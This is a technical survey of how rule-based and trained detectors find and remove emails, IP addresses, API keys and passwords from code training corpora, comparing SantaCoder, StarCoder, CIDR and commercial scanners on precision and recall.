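Email and IP addresses have general formats that no single provider controls. An email address has a series of characters without spaces, an @ sign, a domain name, a dot and at least two more characters, as in the invented address anna.berg@firm.example.

SantaCoder's scrubber takes its email and IP address patterns from BigScience, an earlier project that trained a model on ordinary text in many languages, according to the scrubber's published code, BigCode's *pii-lib*. The email pattern makes mistakes in code, where the @ sign has other uses. Python uses it to multiply matrices, for example, so the pattern matches `W@x.reshape` in `W@x.reshape(1, -1)` as an email address. It also matches `git@github.com`, which appears in commands for downloading projects and doesn't identify anybody.

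An IPv4 address is four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots, and a software version such as 2.4.1.7 can have the same form. A pattern that matches only the numbers can't distinguish the two, so a rule that ignores the surrounding text will sometimes misclassify them.

Names and passwords don't follow even a general pattern. Meli and colleagues excluded passwords from their search because a password can be almost any string. Ben Allal and colleagues left names, usernames and passwords for future work.

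### Nearby keywords

A keyword rule checks the words near a string and ignores the string's form. It can therefore find secrets that no format rule would, such as "sunflower" in the line `db_password = "sunflower"`, which it flags because the variable's name contains "password".

The rule works only if programmers choose the expected names. For example, the keyword rule in *detect-secrets* misses `login = "hunter2"`, according to the tool's documentation. A keyword rule can also wrongly flag a line such as `password_hint = "Use 8 characters"`, where the string is only a message to the user.

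Some scanners look for a keyword near text that has the format of a key. Keys for the AI services DeepSeek and OpenAI can both begin with "sk-", so a rule for DeepSeek may require the word "deepseek" within the 40 characters before the key. Semgrep found that this fails when a programmer connects to DeepSeek through OpenAI's software library, because "deepseek" then appears only in a web address after the key. Programmers also put DeepSeek keys in variables named after OpenAI. A scanner that tests whether keys work must identify the service that issued them, but a corpus builder who only wants to remove keys can drop the keyword requirement and accept some extra false matches.

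### Randomness thresholds

Keys are usually random and ordinary text isn't, so many scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i, and the sum runs over the string's distinct characters. The result is in bits per character. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0. In "password", two of the eight characters are s and the other six are all different, so the score is 0.25 × 2 + 6 × 0.125 × 3 = 2.75.

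By default, *detect-secrets* uses a limit of 4.5 for Base64 strings and 3.0 for hexadecimal strings, which contain only the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f. Gitleaks, another open source scanner, uses 3.5 for keys without a known format.

Short strings can't score high, because a string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n. The blog post *Rare Not Random*, by the maintainer of the scanner Betterleaks, gives the example of the password "mcjrx4", which scores only 2.58 even though its six characters are all different. The Base64 limit of 4.5 requires at least 23 different characters. Amazon's access key IDs have 20 characters, so this rule can never find one.

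A more serious problem is that many harmless strings are just as random as keys. Git labels each recorded change, or commit, with a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits. Programmers copy these hashes into their files to request an exact version of another project. Some services issue keys in the same form. Here are an invented example of each:

- Commit hash: `7c1e4f90b7a2cc35e817d46f0b9e73c12a58e7d4`
- API key: `b04d9a6631fe8b2d5c03d97e4ba1f6d80b26935d`

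A character that occurs n times in a 40-character string adds (n/40) × log₂(40/n) to the entropy. The calculation for the two strings is:

| Times a character occurs | Entropy it adds | Such characters in the hash | Such characters in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.332 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total entropy** | | **3.89** | **3.88** |

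Both strings score well above the limit of 3.0 and close to 4, the maximum for 16 different characters. The formula only counts characters, and a hash function spreads its output over the 16 digits about as evenly as a random number generator does. Raising the limit would therefore exclude keys at the same rate as hashes. Before 2021, many of GitHub's own tokens were 40 hexadecimal digits, which GitHub described as "indistinguishable" from hashes.

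Entropy also ignores the order of the characters. The string "abcdefghijklmnop" has 16 different letters and scores exactly 4, more than the hash or the key.

*Rare Not Random* proposes measuring how rare a string is instead. A language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into small pieces. Dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens gives 8 for "password", which is one token, and 1.1 for a made-up GitHub key of 24 characters and 22 tokens. The blog post tested this on CredData, a labelled collection of secrets and similar-looking strings from real projects:

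| Rule for candidate strings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of at least 3.5 | 21.1% | 70.4% |
| Fewer than 2.5 characters per token | 57.3% | 98.6% |

The limit of 2.5 was chosen after plotting the same data, so the new rule would probably do somewhat worse on other data. The difference is still large. But the rule can't tell the commit hash from the API key, since a tokenizer breaks both into small pieces. It also misses passwords made of common words, such as "password123".

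### Exception lists

Because these rules flag so many harmless strings, scanners add exceptions that discard some of the matches. The string AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX has the format of an Amazon key ID, but a person can see that it is a placeholder. Meli and colleagues discarded a match if it failed any of three tests:

- Its entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for that type of key.
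- It contained an English word of at least five letters, from a list of 2,298 words common in code.
- It contained four or more repeated or consecutive characters, such as AAAA, ABCD or DCBA.

The minimum word length matters because random keys can contain words by chance. The word test would wrongly discard about one in 2,200 random Amazon key IDs if all 2,298 words had five letters, and about one in 56 if they all had four. Meli and colleagues chose the limit by judgement after examining matches by hand, because they had too few keys of known status to test it.

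*detect-secrets* also skips any line that a programmer has marked with the comment "pragma: allowlist secret". This is useful when the programmer knows that a string is harmless, but a corpus builder who leaves the feature on is trusting the judgement of strangers, some of whom may have added the comment just to silence a warning.

### SantaCoder's pipeline

SantaCoder's scrubber, built by Ben Allal and colleagues in late 2022, combines these rules to find emails, IP addresses and keys. It replaces every string that matches the email pattern, but checks possible IP addresses and keys against a series of exceptions first.

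For IP addresses, the program first checks that each match is valid. It then skips private addresses, which work only inside a local network, and 14 addresses of popular public DNS servers, which translate website names into IP addresses. The team didn't consider either kind sensitive.

Most of the IP addresses made of four single digits, such as 2.4.1.7, that the team checked were version numbers. The program therefore skips them unless "dns" or "server" appears within 100 characters. This misses few real addresses, because only 10,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses have this form. However, the program still mistakes version numbers like 3.14.2.1 for addresses and replaces them with different ones.

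For keys, the team ran *detect-secrets* with its format and entropy rules on and its keyword rules off. They then added exceptions as they found errors:

| Change | Error it addressed | What it can leave in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off keyword rules | The rules flagged common words such as "password" instead of keys | Passwords made of ordinary words |
| Skip standard ID numbers, templates and sequences | The scanner flagged harmless strings | Keys in the form of an ID number |
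| Require the string to be gibberish | Entropy rules flagged file paths and web addresses, even with other limits | Secrets that contain readable words |
| Skip strings the size of a hash near words such as "sha", "md5", "hash" or "byte" | The scanner flagged hashes as keys | Keys of the same length near those words |
| Keep all keys in files where over 2% of lines mention hashes | Removing strings could corrupt these files | Every key in those files |

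The gibberish test is a small statistical model trained on internet standards documents to recognize normal text, which makes it a trained component in a system of hand-written rules. It is off by default in *detect-secrets* because it makes the tool ignore secrets such as "password". This drawback mattered less for SantaCoder, whose developers had already stopped looking for passwords.

The hash filter is meant to solve the problem in the worked example by using the surrounding text. Suppose a file contains the line `LIBRARY_COMMIT = "7c1e…"`, with the invented hash written out in full. The entropy rule flags the hash, and the gibberish test confirms that it isn't readable text. "Commit" isn't among the words Ben Allal and colleagues list, so unless one of those words is nearby, the program treats the hash as a key and replaces it. A user who runs the file will then request a version that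 doesn't exist. Conversely, the program leaves the API key in place if it appears next to a comment about hashing.

Under the 2% exemption, a single mention is enough to exempt any file with fewer than 50 lines. A hardcoded key could therefore remain in a 30-line login script that imports a hashing function, and login scripts are an obvious place to find such keys. If the program searches for the letters "sha" anywhere in a line, words such as "shape" and "share" count too.

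These choices make sense for a team that wanted to avoid damaging its training data, but each one lowers recall to raise precision. Other developers have copied them. *Redact PII during data preprocessing* describes GitLab's use of SantaCoder's approach on its own training data, including the gibberish test and the exception for hashes.

### What SantaCoder's rules found

To test the pipeline, Ben Allal and colleagues took 4,000 files in 11 programming languages and selected 400 that were likely to contain private data. Twelve BigCode members labelled the files, one person per file, and another member reviewed all the labels. The team then ran an early version of its detection tools on the files and corrected labels that the comparison showed to be wrong.

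| Type of data | Number in the 400 files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 214 | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| IP addresses | 99 | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Keys | 34 | Almost 80% | Slightly above 50% |

These percentages mean that the pipeline found about 18 of the 34 keys and wrongly flagged about five other strings. With more rules or fewer exceptions, it found more keys but also produced more false positives.

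With only 34 keys, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 69%. The file selection also favours the pipeline, because the team chose the 400 files with *detect-secrets* and with patterns for emails and IP addresses, including the IP pattern it was testing. A file whose only secret matched no rule would rarely get into the benchmark. The scores also leave out names, usernames and passwords, which the volunteers labelled but the pipeline doesn't look for. The same rules later did far worse on a wider benchmark.

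The team then ran the pipeline on three languages from The Stack:

| | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files scanned | 15,148,604 | 25,124,914 | 23,670,848 |
| Files with a flagged string | 1,224,632 (8.1%) | 1,588,453 (6.3%) | 835,198 (3.5%) |
| Flagged strings | 3,255,053 | 2,757,169 | 2,468,183 |
| Files changed | 1,040,809 | 1,506,766 | 744,842 |

About 184,000 of the flagged Python files stayed unchanged, some because they contained only private IP addresses or the addresses of popular DNS servers. The lower share for JavaScript may come from an earlier step that removed files with very long lines or few letters and digits. IP addresses were most common in Python, keys in JavaScript and emails in Java.

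Like Chu and colleagues' count, these figures include false positives and omit whatever the rules missed. Chu and colleagues also used *detect-secrets*, but flagged about 18% of their Python files, more than twice SantaCoder's share. SantaCoder's many exceptions probably explain part of this gap, and differences between the two corpora could also contribute.

The median flagged file had only one flagged string, but one in a thousand flagged Python files had 135 or more. Some of these files were lists of email addresses. Others contained long encoded data, such as an image written as text, which the program had split into many pieces and flagged as keys. A few files can therefore add many false positives.

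### Keeping only common strings

SantaCoder's rules try to recognize private data and keep everything else. *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier code completion system for which Microsoft's developers did the reverse. They trained it on 1.2 billion lines of Python, C#, JavaScript and TypeScript from more than 52,000 popular GitHub projects.

A program split each file into its parts, such as variable names, comments and literals (strings and numbers typed directly into the code). It replaced every comment with the same marker, and replaced literals with markers for "string" or "number", except for the 200 most common strings and 50 most common numbers in each language. The strings it kept included "POST", "en" and "default".

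This method would remove "sunflower" from the invented line `db_password = "sunflower"` without any rule about passwords. It would also remove a key in a format that no scanner recognizes, or a person's name in a licence header. A secret in a literal could survive only if it were one of the 200 most common strings in its language, a list short enough for a person to read through. The remaining gap is in variable and function names, which Svyatkovskiy and colleagues kept so that suggestions would fit the user's code. For example, a function called `email_anna_berg` would still contain a person's name.

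This filtering removes much of the training data. The 200 common strings made up 18% of all strings in Python, 13% in C# and 20% in JavaScript and TypeScript, so the program removed at least 80% of the strings in every language. It kept 58% to 70% of the numbers. The loss is acceptable for a system that finishes a line of code, but a model that has never trained on a comment has no examples of how an English description relates to the code below it, and people now use code models largely by describing what they want.

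### Scanning only comments and strings

A less drastic method is to scan only the parts of a file where private data is most likely. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a dataset of 4,687 private repositories, with 1.03 billion lines of code, that companies agreed to share. Its scrubber scans only the comments and strings in code files, but it scans all of the text in configuration and documentation files, where a password can appear anywhere.

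Scanning only strings and comments prevents some of the worst damage to code. The matrix multiplication `W@x.reshape(1, -1)` resembles an email address, but it is outside any string or comment, so the scrubber doesn't apply the email rule to it. The restriction also makes loose patterns less dangerous. Savenkov lists a pattern for one kind of token, three runs of letters and digits separated by dots, that taken literally also matches `os.path.join`, a common Python function. However, the restriction may weaken keyword rules, which need the variable's name as well as the string. Given `db_password = "sunflower"`, a scanner that receives only "sunflower" can't use the variable's name to identify it as a password.

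The scrubber combines five detectors:

- Gitleaks searches for over 100 known secret formats.
- A set of patterns covers emails, phone numbers, IP addresses, some tokens and web addresses.
- Another set of rules finds private IP addresses and internal network names.
- A dictionary contains project names, client names and other terms that each company supplies.
- A trained model finds the names of people and organizations.

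Unlike SantaCoder's developers, Savenkov treats private IP addresses as sensitive, because they can reveal how a company's network is organized. The dictionary depends on the companies' cooperation, and nobody can supply such a list for millions of strangers' projects on GitHub.

After replacing what it finds, the program scans the current files again. If a final check finds any remaining secret, serious personal data, forbidden file or internal network address, the program withholds the whole repository until a person has investigated. The check catches secrets that the program found but failed to remove. It can't catch secrets that none of the detectors recognize, so a repository can pass the check and still contain one.

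The dataset also includes each project's full history, where the scrubber is weaker. Running Gitleaks and the name detector on every old version of every file would take too much computation, so Savenkov uses only the patterns, the dictionary and the network rules on old versions. Those rules may miss a password that survives only in an old version. The patterns also aren't restricted to comments and strings in old versions, so loose ones can damage the code.

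Withholding a repository until someone has investigated it is practical for a few thousand projects, but The Stack's developers downloaded 137 million. If 1% of those failed the check, the developers would need people to investigate about 1.4 million repositories, or would have to discard them.

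## How often are the rules wrong, and why does scale make it worse?

On SantaCoder's 400 test files, almost four in five of the strings that the rules flagged as keys were real. When StarCoder's developers later ran the rules on more files in more languages, the share fell to one in 28. Other scanners' scores vary just as widely from test to test. Faults in the rules explain some of this variation, but much of the rest depends on how common real secrets are in the test files. Real secrets are very rare in a full code corpus.

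### Nine scanners on one benchmark

The broadest comparison of scanners uses SecretBench, a collection of labelled strings from 818 public GitHub repositories. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) built it by searching a public copy of more than 2.9 million repositories with 761 patterns, nearly all from the open source scanner TruffleHog. They dropped forks, one-person projects and inactive projects, then picked a small set of repositories that together covered as many kinds of secret as possible. TruffleHog and Gitleaks flagged 97,479 strings in this set, counting repeats. Two researchers inspected each string and the surrounding code, and judged 15,084 (15%) to be real secrets. They did not try any of these secrets on the services they were for.

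*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on these repositories and measured recall in two ways. Recall by place counts every occurrence of a secret and requires the scanner to report the right commit, file and line. Recall by secret counts each distinct secret once per repository, wherever the scanner found it.

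| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall by place | Recall by secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" (unnamed product) | 86,607 | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | not measured | 17% |
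| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | not measured | 67% |

No scanner did well on both precision and recall. Three in four alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed most secrets. (The paper's text gives its recall as 6%, which matches neither figure in the results.) Five of the nine scanners had a precision below 7%. SpectralOps found two-thirds of the distinct secrets, but it raised more than 300 alerts for each correct one.

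Recall per distinct secret is more useful to a corpus builder than recall per occurrence, because once a scanner has found one copy of a key, a plain text search can find all the others.

As Basak and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark favours Gitleaks and TruffleHog, because people labelled only strings that those two scanners had flagged. A secret that both missed isn't in SecretBench. If another scanner finds it, the comparison counts that as a false alarm, so the other scanners' measured precision is probably somewhat too low. The bias can't explain TruffleHog's 6% precision. The comparison also leaves out detect-secrets, the tool behind SantaCoder's key rules, because it doesn't print the secrets it finds.

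### What the scanners got wrong

Basak and colleagues read 50 random false alarms and 50 missed secrets from each scanner to find the causes. Many of the false alarms came from loose patterns. Whispers looks for text ending in "key" or "token", so it flagged placeholders such as "testkey", but it missed real keys that had no such word in the expected place. TruffleHog's rule for GitLab tokens accepts any run of 20 to 22 characters near the word "gitlab", so it flagged "add-a-file-using-the-" in the web address of a GitLab help page.

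Entropy rules caused many other false alarms. The string "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scores about 4.1 bits per character, almost the same as a random string of 47 letters and digits. Commit hashes were also a common false alarm. More than two-thirds of the candidates in SecretBench belong to a leftover category of random strings and harmless identifiers like these, and fewer than 1% of the candidates in that category are real secrets.

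Detection tools missed some secrets because they were designed to avoid false alarms. For example, ggshield skips HTML files for this reason, but HTML is one of the five file types with the most real secrets in SecretBench.

The scanners also missed different kinds of secrets. TruffleHog found 98% of the database and server addresses containing credentials, while Gitleaks found 41%. Gitleaks found 99% of the private cryptographic keys, while TruffleHog found 59%. A developer could raise recall by running several scanners together, but would also get most of the false alarms from each.

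### Newer tests

Four tests of TruffleHog give very different pictures of the same scanner:

| Test | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues, 2023 | SecretBench | 6% | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Random findings from about 843,000 repositories | Under 3.4% | Not measured |
| *IssueGuard*, 2026 | GitHub issue reports | 55% | 94% |
| Gorijala, 2026 | One organization's web applications | 90% | 36% |

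The survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, most closely matches a corpus builder's situation. They ran TruffleHog on repositories from GitHub, GitLab and the Chinese site Gitee, and got about 4.4 million findings. Two reviewers read a random sample of 2,000, with a third to settle disagreements, and judged fewer than 3.4% to be real leaks. Two rules, for GitHub and GitLab tokens, produced 72% of all findings, and many of these were commit hashes or default settings.

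The other two tests used narrower material. *IssueGuard* (2026) tested scanners on the text of GitHub issues, where Gitleaks scored about the same as TruffleHog. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) compared nine scanners on 198 values from one organization's web applications. SecretFinder, one of the nine, had a precision of 4.3%. Gorijala wrote the scanner that ranked first and, while developing it, knew which types of key the organization used.

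Even whether a scanner has higher precision or higher recall can depend on the benchmark. Gitleaks had 46% precision and 88% recall on SecretBench, which was built partly with Gitleaks. Wang and colleagues also made a set of 97 strings that TruffleHog had flagged, 57 of which were real secrets. On that set, Gitleaks had 79% precision and 46% recall.

A filter's precision depends partly on what share of the strings it checks are real secrets. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used a test set of 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, all selected by pattern matching. A program that flagged every string in that set would have 50% precision. Its precision would be far lower on a code corpus, where real secrets make up a much smaller share of the strings.

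### Real keys are rare

Suppose a share p of the files in a corpus contain a key. A rule flags a share r of those files, which is its recall, and wrongly flags a share f of all the other files. Then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Take a corpus of 300 million files, about the size of StarCoder's training data, in which one file in 1,000 contains a key. A rule with 50% recall finds the keys in 150,000 of the 300,000 files that have one. If it also flags 1% of the other 299.7 million files, that adds about three million false alarms, and its precision is about 5%. Cutting the false alarms tenfold, to 0.1% of files, raises the precision only to 33%. The table gives the precision of such a rule for other shares:

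| Files that contain a key | 1% of other files flagged | 0.1% of other files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

A reasonable guess is that one file in 1,000 contains a secret. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, found working secrets on 2.76 million of 2.67 billion web pages, or about one page in 970. The share may be lower for code. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a count by GitGuardian, the company behind ggshield, which found at least one secret in 4.61% of 69.6 million public repositories. The repositories that The Stack's developers downloaded had about 380 files each. If each affected repository had one file with a secret, about one file in 8,000 would contain one. This figure is rough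 because many repositories have more than one such file and GitGuardian's detectors make mistakes.

A larger corpus doesn't by itself lower a rule's precision, because the formula doesn't include the number of files. But keys are far more common in small tests than in the full corpus, so the tests overstate precision. SantaCoder's 400 files had 34 keys. If each key were in a different file, a rule that found half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other files would be right 17 times and wrong about four times. Its precision would be about 80%, close to what SantaCoder's rules scored. On the 300 million files, the same rule would have a precision of 5%.

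Developers can't avoid this by taking a small random sample. If one file in 1,000 has a key, a random sample of 400 files will contain no keys about two times in three. A small sample also can't prove that false alarms are rare. If a rule raises no false alarms in 400 harmless files, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, which would mean more than two million wrongly flagged files in the full corpus.

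False alarms also add up across rules. Even if each of 761 patterns wrongly matches only one file in 100,000, together they could wrongly flag about 0.8% of all files.

False alarms also add up across files for a developer who discards a whole repository if a rule flags any file in it. If 1% of files had a false alarm, independently of each other, 95% of repositories with 300 files would have at least one. The patterns used for SecretBench matched something in about 77% of the repositories searched. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. TruffleHog reported something in only 7.3% of the repositories in the survey by Wang and colleagues, and repositories with more than 50 findings produced three-quarters of the total.

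### New languages

StarCoder's developers tested SantaCoder's rules on a wider range of code. They used 4,000 files, most of them about 50 lines long, from a collection that paid workers had labelled. The collection covered 31 programming languages, while SantaCoder's test had covered 11.

| | SantaCoder's test: precision / recall | StarCoder's test: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | Over 90% / over 90% | 96.20% / 97.47% |
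| IP addresses | Over 80% / over 80% | 71.29% / 87.71% |
| Keys | Almost 80% / slightly above 50% | 3.62% / 49.15% |

The email score is for a repaired version of the pattern. An email address looks the same in every programming language, which is probably why this rule performed best.

For keys, recall hardly changed. The rules found about 58 of the 118 keys, but they also flagged roughly 1,540 strings that weren't keys.

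Precision fell partly because keys were rarer in StarCoder's files, at about three per 100, than in SantaCoder's pre-selected files, which had 8.5 per 100. If the number of false alarms per file had stayed the same, precision would have dropped from almost 80% to about 54%. The rest of the fall, to under 4%, came from a rise in false alarms from about one per 100 files to almost 40.

StarCoder's developers found that many of these were in languages such as Go and C#, which the earlier test had hardly covered. But SantaCoder's developers had also added exceptions in response to errors they saw, so their rules probably worked better on the files they had looked at than on new ones. The comparison gives one score for all 31 languages, so we can't separate these two effects. A score for just the languages SantaCoder's developers had used would help.

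Labelling mistakes can't explain much of the difference. In a check of 300 files, the workers found 91% of the keys. If they missed a similar share in the test files, about a dozen of the 1,540 false alarms would really be keys. The choice of files matters more. About 60% of the labelled collection came from files that detect-secrets or the email and IP patterns had already flagged, and such files are likely to set off the rules more often than random ones. They are also more likely to contain keys, so precision on a random sample could be higher or lower than 3.62%.

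### Keeping the rules up to date

A scanner's rules can also become less accurate after a test, because companies introduce new services and change their key formats. When Basak and colleagues compared the nine scanners, nobody had updated the rules in Whispers since August 2021, and TruffleHog had no rule for the keys of two services in the benchmark.

Adding rules brings diminishing returns. More than half of the 761 patterns used to build SecretBench matched nothing in the roughly 89,000 active repositories that remained after the first selection. A rule for an obscure service can take as much work to write and maintain as one for Amazon, even if it almost never matches anything.

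Rules can have faults that nobody notices for years. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated artificial keys from the rules' own patterns and put them in 12 contexts, including quoted strings, configuration files and web addresses. When a comma or closing bracket came directly after the key, Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it could otherwise recognize. Its rules for those types accept only a few characters after the key, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon.

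This fault has less effect in most programming languages, because keys in code are in quotation marks. It matters more in unquoted text, such as web addresses, where an "&" often follows a key.

Mishra's own scanner had a different fault. The rules for two types of key failed whenever the key ended in a hyphen, which happens about once in 64 keys. The first repair fixed this but made both rules miss keys followed directly by a hyphen, which they had previously found. A second repair handled both cases. The full set of tests ran in less than 20 seconds, so developers can check every change to a rule, provided someone has thought of the right cases to test.

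### Real secrets and placeholders can look the same

Even a perfect pattern can only describe the text of a secret, not what the secret protects. *AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the password "123456" protected a customer database at a public internet address, and another in which a longer, more random password protected only a test database on a programmer's own computer. A rule that ignores simple passwords because they look like placeholders would leave the first password in the corpus and remove the second.

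The information needed to tell a real secret from a fake one may be in another file. Basak and colleagues examined 100 pairs of a database password and the address of its database, and in seven pairs the two were in separate files. Wang and colleagues describe a private key in a file of its own, with nothing to show whether it was real. A payment program elsewhere in the project loaded that file, which suggested the key was in use. A scrubber that handles each file separately can't connect the key to the program.

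Placeholders can greatly outnumber real secrets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched conversations between people and a chatbot for text that resembled an API key. Patterns flagged 1,380 conversations, but many of the strings were placeholders that the chatbot had written for the user to fill in. A trained classifier narrowed these conversations to 209, and the researchers checked those by hand and found real secrets in 111. The classifier may also have discarded some real secrets. As chatbots write more of the code on GitHub, code corpora will probably contain more of these placeholders.

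Keyword rules also flag ordinary sentences, such as an instruction that the user will need an API key. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied downloadable packages of instructions and code for AI agents. A keyword search flagged the descriptions of 4,127 packages, but only 309 remained after they checked for signs of risk, such as a verb like "send" or "store", within three sentences of each keyword.

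People don't always agree about what counts as a secret. Basak and colleagues asked programmers who had published some of the strings in SecretBench whether the labels were right. Of the 56 who answered, 44 fully agreed, six disagreed and six weren't sure. Some may have been reluctant to admit a leak, but the answers suggest no scanner could match everyone's judgement.

A scrubber that replaces a placeholder with a marker such as "<KEY>" usually does little harm, since both show that a key belongs there. Leaving a weak but real password in the corpus is a more serious error.

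### Testing whether a key works

A scanner can test each string on the service it seems to belong to, which mostly removes the need to judge the string by its appearance. Turning on this feature in TruffleHog raised its precision on SecretBench from 6% to 90%, according to Basak and colleagues, but cut the number of findings from almost 100,000 to 611. At 90% precision, about 550 of those were correct, compared with 5,426 without the test, so the feature removed about nine in ten correct findings along with the false alarms.

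Many of the lost secrets had probably stopped working. Others may have belonged to services that TruffleHog couldn't reach or had no way to test. For example, a password for a database on a company's internal network fails the test even if it still works inside the company. The test also doesn't help with personal data.

Leon, who works for TruffleHog's maker, Truffle Security, used the feature on a much larger collection, the 400-terabyte December 2024 release of Common Crawl. Many developers use this public archive of web pages to train language models. Leon reported only secrets that a service had accepted. There were 11,908, and 63% of them appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Leon adds that Common Crawl contains far more strings that resemble secrets but did not pass this test.

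The scan shows that many working secrets reach training data and that some appear often enough for a model to memorize them easily. Its count of secrets is a minimum, and its figures describe web pages rather than code repositories.

Testing whether keys still work is useful for deciding which ones to report. Truffle Security worked with the affected providers to revoke or replace several thousand of those it found. Testing is less suitable for deciding what to delete from a corpus, because it leaves in revoked keys, which are a small risk, and passwords and personal data, which are a larger one. It also means using strangers' credentials without their permission, which SecretBench avoided.

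### The case for rules

Despite these errors, rules have practical advantages, most obviously speed. Basak and colleagues ran all 761 patterns on more than two billion files in about 22 hours, using Google's servers. Leon scanned Common Crawl with 20 high-performance servers with 16 processors each.

Developers can also see why a rule failed and correct it. StarCoder's developers noticed that SantaCoder's email pattern was producing false alarms on their benchmark. One short edit, which needed no new labelled data, raised the pattern's F1 from 81.8% to 96.83%. The developers measured this on the same files in which they had found the errors, so the gain on new files may be smaller. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that they switched to a trained detector for code in the next version of the model but still used a plain email pattern for scientific papers.

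Rules are especially dependable when the developer knows which secrets to expect. In Mishra's tests, when keys were in a standard position, each scanner found either all the keys of a given type or none. A developer who adds a correct rule for a missing type can therefore expect to find nearly every key of that type. When Gorijala gave other scanners six extra rules for the organization's own secret types, the best of those scanners did about as well as the winning scanner on secrets in plain text.

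Low precision may be less of a problem for a corpus than it sounds. In the example above, a rule with 5% precision wrongly flags only 1% of the files. A security team that had to investigate those three million false alarms would give up on the rule, but a corpus builder could drop the files. That loses some good code but doesn't leave broken programs in the training data.

A builder can't make up for low recall in this way. If the rules miss half the keys, those keys stay in the corpus, and loosening the rules to catch more also multiplies false alarms. The argument for rules is therefore strong for emails and keys with distinctive prefixes, but weak for passwords and keys that look like hashes.

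### Computing time and human labour

Scanning a corpus or searching it for more copies of known secrets takes about twice as much computing time when the corpus doubles in size. Developers can split both jobs across as many machines as they can afford. Testing keys takes little computing because one request is enough to check every copy of a key, but services may limit how many requests they accept.

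Checking the flagged strings by hand takes far more work, and that work also grows in proportion to the corpus. The rule in the example flags about 3.1 million files. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 26,000 hours, or 13 years for one full-time employee. Chen and colleagues needed three researchers to review 1,427 cases, 907 of which they judged harmless.

The work of writing and repairing rules depends more on the number of services, key formats and programming languages than on the number of files. A larger corpus usually includes more of all three, but someone has to keep updating the rules even if the corpus doesn't grow.

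The rarer secrets are, the more files people must read to measure recall. If one file in 1,000 has a key, they would have to read about 100,000 random files to find 100 keys, whether the corpus contains ten million files or a billion. StarCoder's developers paid workers to label 12,000 files. Choosing files that a scanner has already flagged takes much less work, but the resulting test can reveal little about the kinds of secret that the scanner misses.

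## Do trained detectors do better than rules?

Trained detectors are clearly better than rules at finding keys. On a set of 4,000 test files, SantaCoder's rules found half of the keys, and only one in 28 of the strings they flagged was a real key. BigCode's trained detector found four in five keys, and about three in five of the strings it flagged were real. The two scored almost the same on emails. A trained detector can also find names and passwords, which have no pattern for a rule to match. But it needs thousands of labelled examples and much more computing, and its mistakes are harder to trace.

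### How a detector marks a string

Most of these detectors are token classifiers, which are language models with a last layer that gives each token a label, such as "password" or "not sensitive", instead of predicting the next token. A token classifier can use the text on both sides of a token, so a variable name before a key and a comment after it can both help identify the key.

The labels also have to show where each string starts and ends. A common scheme has five tags, and de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, use it in a detector that OpenAI released in 2026. B marks the beginning of a sensitive string, I the inside, E the end, S a string of a single token, and O everything outside. For the invented line `db_password = "sunflower-42"`, the correct tags might be:

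| Token | `db_password` | `=` | `"` | `sun` | `flower` | `-` | `42` | `"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | O | O | O | B | I | I | E | O |

Privacy Filter has eight categories of private data. Each category has its own B, I, E and S tags, and all eight share one O tag, so the model chooses among 33 tags for each token.

Choosing the most likely tag for each token separately can produce a string that begins and never ends. Suppose a password has three tokens, and the model gives them these probabilities:

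| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a password | B: 0.80 | I: 0.45 | E: 0.70 |
| Outside | O: 0.20 | O: 0.55 | O: 0.30 |

Taken separately, the most likely tags are B, O, E, but that sequence is invalid because only I or E can follow B. Of the two valid sequences, B, I, E has a probability of 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.252, and O, O, O has 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.033. The program therefore marks the whole password, even though O was slightly more likely than I for the middle tag.

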